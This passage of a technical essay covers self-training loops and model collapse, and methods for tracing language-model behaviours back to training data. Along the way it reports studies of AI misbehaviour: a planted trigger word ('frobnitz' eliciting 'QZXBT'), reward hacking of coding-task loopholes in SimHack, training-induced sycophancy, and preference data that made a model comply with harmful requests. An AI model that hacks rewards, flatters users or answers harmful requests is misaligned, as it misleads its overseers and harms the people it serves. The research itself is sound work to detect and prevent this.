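Suppose there are three kinds of response, with selection weights exp(r) of 1, 2 and 4, and the model initially produces them 50, 40 and 10 per cent of the time. After one round the shares are 29, 47 and 24 per cent, and after five they are 0.4, 11 and 88.5 per cent. The average weight rises from 1.7 to 2.2 in the first round and to 3.8 by the fifth. Each round's gain is the variance of the weights divided by their average, which is the Price equation with the selection weight itself as the trait. Repeated selection eventually removes the variance that these gains depend on. Ferbach and colleagues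 prove that the average weight approaches its maximum and the variance of the weights approaches zero.

Diversity need not vanish completely, because responses tied for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives all correct solutions the same reward, so in theory they all survive, along with any errors the verifier accepts. A judge with finely graded scores, however, would eventually leave only the highest-scoring responses. In practice, random drift also removes some of the tied responses.

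Small errors in the reward can build up too. If two styles start out equally common and a judge scores one of them just 0.05 higher, that style is about 150 times as common after 100 rounds. If the judge slightly preferred the other style, that one would become more common instead. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that loops without outside data are unstable in this sense, and that mixing in a fixed set of reference data can make them stable. When users choose from four candidates, the proof guarantees stability only if reference data makes up more than 75 per cent of the mixture, although a smaller share might be enough in practice.

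Keeping all the old data is a weaker safeguard when new samples are filtered. In the theory of Qiao and colleagues, every round adds only the samples closest to some ideal, and the pool's variance goes to zero even though the original data never leave it. Suppose the ideal is the current mean and the filter keeps the closest half of the samples. The kept half of a normal distribution has only 14 per cent of its variance. Without random error, the pool would have about 2 per cent of its original variance after 100 rounds, compared with 98 per cent without a filter. By then the original data are only one hundredth of the pool, and nearly everything else comes from increasingly narrow selections.

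The researchers are concerned with hospitals and banks that cannot share records and must judge synthetic data by their own. A hospital that sees few young patients could discard realistic records of young people because they look unusual. The researchers propose that several institutions compute a common reference together without exchanging records. The theorem assumes a single ideal and a starting point fairly close to it, so it applies better to a judge that prefers one style than to a test suite that accepts many different programs.

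### The OLMo-2 experiment and real pipelines

Much of the evidence for collapse comes from very small models or from mathematical analysis. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, used larger models, OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose pretraining data are public. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. Unlike in the chains of Guo and colleagues, each round started from the previous round's weights, so changes to the model could build up. In some runs the model wrote each text without a prompt, and in others it continued from 64 tokens of the original corpus.

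| Model and start of each text | Average on six benchmarks before | After round 1 | After round 3 | Perplexity on original corpus, before and after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, nothing | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 11.0, 11.8 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 11.0, 12.0 |
| 13B, nothing | 65.3 | 64.5 | 63.6 | 9.6, 10.2 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 9.6, 10.1 |

The declines are small but appear in every condition. The researchers also had the 7B model write three times as much text and kept a third of it, chosen for low, middling or high perplexity. None of these selections raised the average above its starting point. Filtering by perplexity uses only the model's own probabilities, so it adds no outside information about which texts are good.

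The fall might have come from the training settings instead of the text, since more training at a high learning rate can damage any model. As a control, the researchers used the same settings to train on a billion tokens of the existing corpora. The 13B model averaged 65.1 or 65.3 after this training, depending on the corpus, and 64.5 after training on its own text. This suggests that the text caused the fall, but the gap is under one point and the paper reports no variation between repeated runs. The 7B controls are hard to use because one gained 19 points on a reading test after training on data the model had already trained on. Two different corpora also gave exactly the same perplexity, which looks like an error in the table.

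Nakamura and colleagues tested one family of models with one training recipe, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that collapse is inherent to naive self-training. Alemohammad and colleagues found that a small Qwen model improved, at least for a while, after training on its own unfiltered text. They used a learning rate sixty times lower than that of the 7B OLMo model and two hundred times less text, and they ran only one generation. No experiment has yet varied the model and these settings separately, so it is unclear which explains the different results.

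A second conclusion is that successful self-improvement depends on people designing pipelines that bring in outside intelligence. The OLMo-2 study did not run such a pipeline, but this fits the results with quality and random filters. It also fits the published recipes, which combine human writing with verifiers and outside models and distil for a stage or two, not ten generations.

Because of these differences, the laboratory loops are a poor guide to how fast a commercial model would degrade. Many of them also omit the selection that real pipelines do constantly. A pipeline with a reliable verifier and plenty of human text is well protected against random drift, but less protected against a judge whose small preferences recur in every round, since more samples would only make the model respond to those preferences more consistently.

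Drawing fresh samples from the current model is not a complete safeguard either. *Denser ≠ Better* examines on-policy distillation in which the model is its own teacher. The method speeds up specialisation in a new domain but does not stop the model from forgetting earlier skills, and it can collapse on material unlike its training data.

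## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

A developer who notices an unintended behaviour after several rounds of training will want to know which examples caused it. Methods for *training-data attribution* estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. These estimates are hard to check even for a fixed dataset, and harder to interpret when the model wrote its own data.

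### Leaving one example out

The ideal way to measure a training example's effect on a behaviour is to retrain the model without that example and see how the behaviour changes. Doing this for every example in a dataset of a million would take a million extra training runs, and more in practice, because two runs can differ by chance. Researchers therefore estimate the effect from gradients.

One common method, TracIn, adds up small steps. Let f(θ) be the model's loss on a response that shows the behaviour, so that a lower f makes the behaviour more likely. Each time training uses an example z, it moves the weights θ by −η∇ℓ(θ, z), where ℓ is the loss on that example and η the learning rate. This lowers f by about η ∇f · ∇ℓ. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, give the total as

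TracIn(z) = Σ ηⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇ℓ(θⱼ, z),

where the sum runs over the steps j that used z. Suppose ∇f is (2, −1). An example with gradient (1, 1) has a dot product of 1, so one step at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers f by about 0.01. An example with gradient (1, 3) has a dot product of −1 and raises f by the same amount.

The formula assumes that each step is small enough for a linear approximation and that training uses plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with optimizers that rescale the step for each weight. TracIn also counts only the direct effect of each step that uses z, and omits how an early step changes the weights at which all later gradients are computed.

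Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), start from the finished model instead. They use the curvature of the total loss to estimate how the best-fitting weights would move if the training example z counted slightly less. The derivation assumes that the weights sit at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum, and that the curvature matrix may have no inverse. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that influence functions in neural networks often match retraining poorly. They match much more closely the effect of changing the loss on one example while penalising any movement away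 from the trained model.

*TRAK* (2023) compresses each example's gradient with a random projection and combines the results from several trained models or checkpoints. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) explains that the method relies on a linear approximation of the model around its trained weights.

### When an early rollout changes the later ones

These methods all assume that removing one example leaves the others unchanged. But when a model trains on its own rollouts, removing an early one changes the model and therefore the rollouts it generates later. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes between removing the rollout while training on the same later data and removing it and letting the model collect new data. These two experiments are equivalent for a fixed dataset but not for a training loop.

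Suppose an early rollout teaches a model to draw tables, which by itself lowers its final test score by one point. While drawing tables, the model later finds a better method for some problems, and after training on those solutions it scores 60. If we remove the early rollout but keep the same later data, the model still learns the better method and scores 61. If we remove the early rollout and the model generates its own later data, it never finds the method and scores 55. The early rollout therefore appears to lower the score by one point when the later data are held fixed, but to raise it by five when the model regenerates them.

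Rege proves that the sign can flip like this even in a problem with two options and two rounds. Knowing how the model would respond to every possible sequence of later data doesn't help in general, because it doesn't show which sequence a changed model would produce.

Developers can recover the effect from recorded data if the model influences later data only through its own responses. This condition holds for a fixed set of prompts with a fixed verifier, but fails when the network in training also grades the responses. When it holds, developers can reweight the recorded data because they know the probabilities of the responses, provided there is overlap. Each weight is a product over all the later rollouts, so in a long training run a few sequences would carry nearly all the weight.

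The results are more encouraging in Rege's two-option problem, where the gap between the two experiments shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while the direct effect shrinks only in proportion to it. At small learning rates, the gap is therefore small relative to the direct effect. This holds only if neither option's probability gets close to zero, a serious restriction for language models, which give almost every response a tiny probability.

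Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring examples only within a single round, when the data are already fixed. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) follow an example's influence over several rounds and estimate separately how much passes through the weights and how much through later sampling. They tested this on two simulated walking robots by removing sets of samples, retraining with fresh data and comparing the results with the predictions. Including the sampling effect raised the correlation from 0.191 to 0.192 for one robot and left it at 0.218 for the other. The correlations were low either way, and the test covered only two rounds, so the changed policy had little chance to collect different data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling effect may matter more elsewhere.

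### A planted word

An attribution score is easiest to test when the true cause of a behaviour is known. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a known cause and released the test as BehaviorTrace. The planted behaviour was answering prompts that contain the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". Nautiyal first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ten examples of this for 200 steps, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts received a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

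Removing such rollouts and retraining the model confirmed that they mattered. These runs used an earlier, closely matched setup in which the bonus was available throughout training. Of 20 test prompts, the number that produced QZXBT fell by seven, three and six on three random seeds. Removing equally many random rollouts changed nothing on any seed. Even without such rollouts, the model still produced the word on about 65 per cent of the prompts on the first seed, because the ten warm-up examples had already taught it the association.

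Nautiyal then used several methods to rank the rollouts. If N rollouts were boosted, the table gives the share of each method's N top-ranked rollouts that were boosted.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the gradient of the behaviour | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| A version of TRAK | 39.9% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| A version of TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
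| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Random order | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |

The targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking by gradient size (fourth row), which uses no information about QZXBT, beat all of them on two of the three seeds. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. The bonus created such differences and so made gradients larger, which means that large gradients marked the steps where the bonus affected training, regardless of what it rewarded.

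In this test, all the rollouts from one step also shared a single gradient, so no method could separate the boosted ones from the others. Among the early steps that changed the model, every method did about as well as a random ranking.

To examine individual responses, Nautiyal generated new ones from a checkpoint at step 100 and measured how often each method ranked a response containing QZXBT above one from the same group without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Here the confounder was fluency, the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens in a response. By that checkpoint, 82 to 93 per cent of the responses contained QZXBT, so those without it tended to score lower on fluency. In one set of responses, ranking by fluency alone put the QZXBT response first 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 72.1 per cent for gradient size and 66.9 per cent for similarity to the behaviour's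 gradient.

After a correction for fluency, similarity scored 48.6, 62.4 and 62.9 per cent on the three seeds, while gradient size scored 72.6, 52.4 and 73.7. When Nautiyal drew new responses from the second model without further training, its similarity score fell from 62.4 to 52.6, and the confidence interval now included 50. A researcher with only one set of responses could have reported that the method worked or that it didn't, depending on the set.

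On every seed, the gradient of the QZXBT tokens pointed in a direction similar to a target built from natural occurrences of the word in responses. The other tokens can easily outweigh these few in the gradient of a whole response, so scoring short passages may work better than scoring complete rollouts.

The study covers one small model, three seeds and one planted word, and the behaviour began with supervised examples. The logs didn't store the text of the original rollouts, so the tests on individual responses used new ones. A text search for QZXBT would also have found nearly all the right rollouts, so the experiment can't show how useful attribution is for a behaviour without such a marker. The experiment does give good reason to distrust attribution results that aren't compared with gradient size and fluency.

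### Preference and refusal data

Preference datasets are usually complete before training begins, so removing one pair leaves the others unchanged. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri had some success tracing behaviour back to examples in these datasets. In their study, OLMo 2 7B complied after preference training with certain harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

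Researchers calculated the average difference between the model's activations for its new, compliant responses and those for its old refusals. They then ranked the preference pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses matched this average. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and repeating the training reduced harmful responses by 63 per cent. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78 per cent, and leaving out the responses written by four of the 20 models used to produce the data reduced them by 84 per cent.

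The retraining, with random removal as a control, shows that the selected pairs mattered, whereas the ranking alone would show only a correlation. The pairs also made sense to a reader, since in the highest-ranked ones the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Blank and colleagues applied the same method to the sycophancy that Olmo 3 acquired in preference training, but removing as many as 60,000 pairs didn't reduce it. A random 75,000 pairs written by the two Qwen3 models, less than 30 per cent of the full dataset, were enough to produce all of it. If almost any 75,000 pairs are enough, removing a single pair changes practically nothing. Even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out effects would then give every pair a score near zero, although the dataset as a whole made the model much more sycophantic.

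Reading the pairs would not have helped either. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the model never wrongly gave in. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that response was chosen only 10.6 per cent of the time, so a reader might well have expected the data to make the model less sycophantic. The earlier experiment with swapped labels showed that the dataset as a whole caused the behaviour, but no individual pair reveals this.

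The stage of training that appears responsible for a behaviour also depends on the test. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints from three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as at the end of training. One benchmark, like Blank and colleagues' test, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. On that benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 rose only from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent during preference training, whereas Blank and colleagues saw a rise from 12 to 32 per cent. The benchmark uses mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, while Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with a single challenge. Preference training may have had the most effect under mild pressure, when the earlier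 model rarely abandoned correct answers.

A single example can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) built a simple linear model that predicts when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct will refuse a request, based on 75 of its internal features. They measured how one training step on each of 200 prompt-response pairs changed each feature's weight. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal. It also strengthened the link between refusal and requests about religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusal and questions about copyright.

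Habibi and colleagues retrained the language model without the examples that human reviewers had judged misdirected, and its accuracy on 200 test prompts rose from 79.5 to 84.0 per cent, or nine more correct decisions. They acknowledge that they ran only one seed and didn't compare this with removing random examples. Their linear model is also right only 64 to 70 per cent of the time, so changes in its weights may be a poor guide to changes in the language model's behaviour.

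In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples, used several attribution methods to find the examples responsible for seven habits, and retrained without the top 10 or 25 per cent. Except for refusal, this generally reduced the habits no more than removing random examples did. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10 per cent did not make the model say it less. Deleting every bold marker from the training text also did not make the model use bold in fewer of its answers.

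The methods could find the cause of a behaviour when it was concentrated in part of the training data. In a mixture of 6,000 harmful financial examples and 6,000 harmless conversations, removing the half that a language-model judge ranked highest reduced misaligned answers from 18.7 per cent to zero, while removing examples at random reduced them to 13.9 per cent. A method based on influence functions did only slightly better than random removal, at 12.2 per cent.

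Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the habits belonged to an assistant persona the model had already learned, and that fine-tuning brought it out. Training on coding problems alone produced all the habits except refusal, though some were weaker. This result fits their explanation, but it could also mean that every kind of example taught the habits a little. Their runs were short and used low-rank fine-tuning, so filtering might have a different effect in full-scale training.

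### OpenAI's goblins

The best-known attempt to trace a habit in a commercial model concerned ChatGPT's overuse of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for overused phrases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked for the cause.

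The first clue was that goblins appeared mostly in responses using ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it. This made the personality worth investigating, but it was weak evidence about training, because the personality's system prompt included instructions to be playful with language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Those instructions might have produced goblins by themselves.

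OpenAI then audited the rewards by comparing responses with and without creature words that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to responses with "goblin" or "gremlin". Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks simply tend to produce both creature words and high scores.

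Responses with goblins may still have been more playful in other ways, just as the solutions containing "Interestingly" also used a better method. OpenAI could have tested whether the reward responded to the word itself by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the responses again. The 76.2 per cent figure also gives the direction of the preference but not its size.

A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, although the reward had applied only with it. OpenAI therefore tracked the word during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to those without it. Transfer is plausible because the same weights produce both kinds of response, but another part of the training could have raised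 both rates. OpenAI doesn't report a run with the Nerdy reward removed and everything else unchanged.

The habit could also have spread because OpenAI used model-written rollouts in later supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

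OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. This drop is the investigation's most direct evidence of cause, but it only shows the effect of the prompt, because removing a prompt doesn't change what a model has learned. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, for the model to avoid mentioning goblins.

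There is strong evidence that the reward started the habit, even without a comparison run, because reinforcement learning is designed to make rewarded responses more common and the audit showed which ones earned more. It is less clear how the habit then spread. If the two rising curves came from a single reinforcement-learning run, recycled fine-tuning data can't explain the rise during that run, which makes direct transfer more likely. GPT-5.5's goblins could have come from the recycled responses, from further training with the same reward, or from both. Removing the two together couldn't show how much each had contributed. OpenAI would have needed to remove the reward in one run and the recycled responses in another.

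Even that comparison would depend on which responses were counted as recycled goblin examples. A filter for creature words would miss the other playful responses that the same model wrote, and the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that those could pass some of the habit to a closely related model.

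## Comparison runs that separate the causes

One run could remove the goblin reward and another could remove the recycled responses. A full experiment needs more runs, because the sampling settings, the prompt, the filter and the choice of learner can each change the model's final behavior.

In this hypothetical example, a model writes ten solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, following an instruction to check every step. A verifier accepts about 40 per cent of the solutions. The developers delete the instruction, fine-tune the model on the accepted solutions, and repeat the cycle three more times. They test the model on an old benchmark, which it may have seen in pretraining, and on a new one that they wrote afterwards. The scores below are invented, and each represents an average over many runs.

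| Arm | Old benchmark | Fresh benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 50 | 30 |
| Trained on its own samples, no filter | 56 | 31 |
| Trained on its own samples, random filter with the verifier's acceptance rate | 57 | 31 |
| Full recipe | 68 | 40 |
| Full recipe, but with a neutral prompt during generation | 64 | 37 |
| Another base model, untouched | 40 | 28 |
| Another base model, trained on the randomly filtered solutions | 44 | 31 |
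| Another base model, trained on the full recipe's accepted solutions | 47 | 34 |

### What each contrast isolates

The model trained on its own unfiltered samples gains 6 points on the old benchmark and 1 on the fresh one. It received no verdicts, so these gains must come from the rest of the procedure, such as the sampling temperature, repeated passes over the same text or the deleted instruction. This assumes that every trained arm uses the same number of updates and the same learning rate.

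Discarding 60 per cent of the solutions at random makes almost no further difference. The random filter is more useful as a control for the verifier. The verifier's verdicts explain why the full recipe scores higher than the random filter, by 11 points on the old benchmark and 9 on the fresh one.

The gap has this meaning only if both filters keep the same number of solutions to each problem. A verifier accepts more solutions to easy problems and so shifts the mix towards them, while a filter that keeps a random 40 per cent leaves the mix unchanged. The developers can copy the verifier's counts, so that if it accepted seven solutions to a problem, the random filter keeps any seven. They should copy the counts round by round from a paired run of the full recipe, because its acceptance rate rises as the model improves. In GRPO, shuffling the rewards within each group has a similar effect and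 preserves the sizes of the advantages. Even a perfect match isolates the effect of the verifier's verdicts rather than of correctness, so each arm also needs audits like those Moya and colleagues use.

On the old benchmark, 7 of the 18 points gained appear without any verdicts, compared with 1 of 10 on the fresh one. This would suggest that some of the gain on the old benchmark comes from recalling answers or recognising a familiar format. But the fresh benchmark might also be harder or worded differently. Testing a model whose training data predate both benchmarks would help rule out this explanation.

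Regenerating the data under a neutral prompt lowers the score by 4 points on the old benchmark and 3 on the fresh one, so the deleted instruction contributed that much. The developers have to keep the number of accepted solutions equal, since a worse prompt also produces fewer of them. This comparison can be even more informative about side effects, because a deleted prompt made GPT-4o-mini hack more after training on honest solutions.

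The verdicts help the other base model by only 3 points on each benchmark, so much of their benefit seems to depend on training the same model that wrote them. But the other model might just be a poor learner. To check, the developers can have each model write a dataset and train both models on both datasets, as in the crossed experiment with OLMo-2 checkpoints.

### Freezing the first round's rollouts

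Verdicts affect the model directly, through the solutions they select, and indirectly, through the different solutions that the changed model then writes. *Mediation analysis* separates a direct effect from one that passes through an intermediate step. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure both directly and by helping patients sleep.

In the frozen arm, the initial model writes all the solutions in advance, and the verifier filters them as usual. Another arm filters the full recipe's solutions at random. Here are invented scores for the fresh benchmark.

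| Who writes the solutions | Random filter | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The initial model, throughout | 31 | 36 |
| The model as the full recipe improves it | 38 | 40 |

Verdicts on the initial model's solutions add 5 points, and letting the solutions change adds another 4, for a total rise from 31 to 40. In the opposite order, the changed solutions add 7 points and the verdicts add only 2. The "direct effect" of the verdicts is therefore either 5 points or 2, depending on the order. The two effects overlap because the later solutions come from a model that the verdicts have already improved, so training on even a random selection of them carries over some of the verdicts' effect.

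The right order depends on the decision being made. The useful comparison is between 36 and 40 for a developer deciding whether to generate fresh rollouts, and between 38 and 40 for someone who already has the improved model's solutions and is deciding whether to filter them.

Developers can assign the intermediate step here, which medical researchers usually can't do. But freezing the solutions combines two effects, because the solutions stop improving and also match the learner less and less closely. DeepSeek's comparison of initial and fresh samples also combined these effects.

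### Instruments, weights and bounds

An instrument can help developers estimate the effect of a behaviour. Suppose they run the same training recipe 40 times and, in a random half of the runs, give a small bonus for checking one's work. The bonus raises the share of solutions with a check from 40 to 50 per cent, and the share of correct solutions from 60 to 62 per cent. Dividing the 2-point increase by the 10-point increase suggests that a check caused by the bonus makes a solution 20 percentage points more likely to be right. Comparing solutions with and without checks might show a larger gap, because a model may check its work mostly when its solution is already going well.

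This calculation assumes that the bonus affects correctness only through checking. That assumption is hard to defend for a language model, because the same update might also make its solutions longer or change its choice of method. If the bonus made solutions longer and they were scored by a judge that overrates length, the bonus would also fail Li and colleagues' condition for an instrument.

Randomising the bonus among the rollouts of a single run would take less compute but leave no untreated model for comparison, because all the rollouts update the same weights. In GRPO, a bonus also changes the advantages of responses that didn't get it. If four correct responses each score 1 and one gets a bonus of 1, the advantage of that response is +1.73, and the other three get −0.58 despite being correct. Nautiyal randomised bonuses within runs and still had to retrain the model to measure their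 effect.

Importance weighting, which reweights old samples to match a new policy, could replace some arms. A response's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token, so the weights of long responses can vary enormously. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve with variance v, then n old samples are worth about n/eᵛ new ones. Suppose each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. For responses of 1,000 tokens, v is 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5, and a million old samples are worth about 82,000 new ones. If the standard deviation is 0.1, v is 10 and the million samples are worth about 45.

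Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it. A causal reading also requires what Rawat calls consistency, which means the recorded outcome is the one the recorded action leads to. A judge that changes during training creates a similar problem, because the same response might get a different score later.

Without a placebo run, the developers can still calculate bounds on how much the verdicts contributed. Suppose the untouched model scores 30 on the fresh benchmark and the full recipe scores 40. If a placebo run would have scored between 30 and 40, the verdicts contributed between 0 and 10 points, a range too wide to show whether the verifier was worth its cost. That assumption may be false, since random rewards often lowered the accuracy of OLMo models. If the placebo run would have scored 25, the verdicts contributed 15 points.

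### How many runs it takes

Real scores vary from run to run. If σ is the standard deviation between runs with identical settings, the number of runs per arm needed to detect a true difference of δ is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (80 per cent power). By the end of three of Nautiyal's runs with identical settings, the planted word appeared in the responses to 100, 40 and 70 per cent of the test prompts, a standard deviation of 0.3. With that spread, detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 15.7 × 0.09/0.04, or about 35 runs per arm, which comes to about 210 runs for the six trained arms in the first table.

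Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The usual 95 per cent interval extends from 0.16 to beyond 0.5, the largest standard deviation possible for a rate between 0 and 1. The number of runs needed could therefore be from about 10 to 100 per arm.

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) gives a firmer estimate of how much results vary between runs. The study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same GRPO recipe. The resulting models acknowledged between 26 and 90 per cent of their failed attempts, with a standard deviation of 18.9 percentage points. The share of puzzles they solved varied much less, from 34 to 49 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Detecting a 10-point difference would therefore take about 56 runs in each arm of a comparison for admissions of failure, but only about four for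 puzzles solved.

The reward covered solving puzzles but not admitting failure. Feng and colleagues found the same contrast with the phrase "Thanks for the question." After training, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent when nothing in the prompt determined whether to use it, but 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly when a marker in the prompt determined its use. Measuring side effects that the reward does not control may therefore take many more runs than measuring benchmark scores.

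Giving two arms the same random seed may not remove much of this noise. With the seed fixed, the researchers changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples, which affects nothing but rounding. The rate of admitting failure still varied from 19 to 85 per cent.

Other training procedures vary widely in stability. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two of three identical fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7. That gap was larger than any produced by changing the data or recipe. For one of the rewards in *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110.

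By contrast, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of about one percentage point or less on a coding benchmark, smaller than the differences between its arms. Five of the models that Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned differed only in their sample of training documents, and they ended within four points of one another. The simplest way to measure a procedure's noise is to repeat one arm several times before running the others.

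### When one run costs millions

No developer will repeat a training run 35 times if it costs millions of dollars. Most comparisons therefore have to use smaller models or only part of a run.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested whether small runs can predict larger ones. They trained models on programming tasks with known loopholes and recorded the *onset* of hacking, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited a loophole. A model's initial hacking rate was not enough to predict the onset. For each training problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack or anything else, and it learns from real runs how each batch of rollouts changes these probabilities.

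After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median was off by 11.3 per cent, and the predicted ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the real one. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe did worse, with an error of 23.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.67, presumably because the onset varies too much for five runs to estimate it accurately.

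This is encouraging for small-scale proxies, but both models were from the Qwen3 family, and the simulated recipes used the same pool of problems as the reference runs. The simulator would not predict a loophole that only the larger model could find.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a pattern that holds across models. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on examples of unsafe or sycophantic advice in one domain, such as medicine, and tested them in others, such as home repairs. For each pair of domains, the results from different models and training settings fell close to one line:

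Φ⁻¹(rate outside the domain) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate inside the domain).

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe advice 50 per cent of the time inside the domain would give it 16 per cent of the time outside. If the rate inside were 84 per cent, the rate outside would be 42 per cent.

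A developer could fit such a line to models that take little compute to train and apply it to one that takes much more. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's results from those of the others, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. For one pair of domains, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models. Training only the last few layers also made the line flatter for unsafe advice, so a developer has to train the same parts of the network in the proxy runs as in the full-scale run.

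Starting every arm from one saved checkpoint avoids any change of scale. Feng and colleagues ran eight sets of ten continuations from the midpoint of training, varying only the later sampling within each set. The median standard deviation within a set was 0.10, so detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about four continuations per arm, compared with about 14 complete runs. In the least stable set, however, the final rate of admitting failure ranged from 11 to 88 per cent.

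The effect measured by comparing branches can depend on training before the checkpoint. Feng and colleagues penalised drift from the starting model on failed attempts. When training had used this penalty from the start, keeping it on after the midpoint roughly halved the spread among branches compared with switching it off. When they introduced the penalty only at the midpoint, the spread fell on average, but the estimate was too uncertain to establish an effect.

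Good records make it easier to add comparison runs later. Besides saving rejected samples and probabilities, developers can log the prompt and checkpoint that produced each response. A developer in OpenAI's position could then remove every response generated by a model trained with the Nerdy reward, instead of only those that mention goblins.

### Predicting a dataset's effect

Some methods try to predict what a dataset will do before anyone trains on it. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. To predict a dataset's effect, they compare its responses with what the model would naturally write. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score of a training response y to a prompt x as

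v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where v is the persona vector, a gives the model's activations, and y′ is the model's own response to x. The subtraction is needed because a flattering response teaches little to a model that already flatters just as much. If the dataset consists of the model's own unselected samples, the average score is zero, in line with the score identity.

Kowal and colleagues tested these scores by removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining. In each of their four datasets, half the examples were harmless and half had faults such as bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. The scores were better than influence functions at picking out the examples that made a model malicious when the training data were close to the test questions, as with medical advice. They were less reliable for the mathematical mistakes. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142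 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, and required no fine-tuning.

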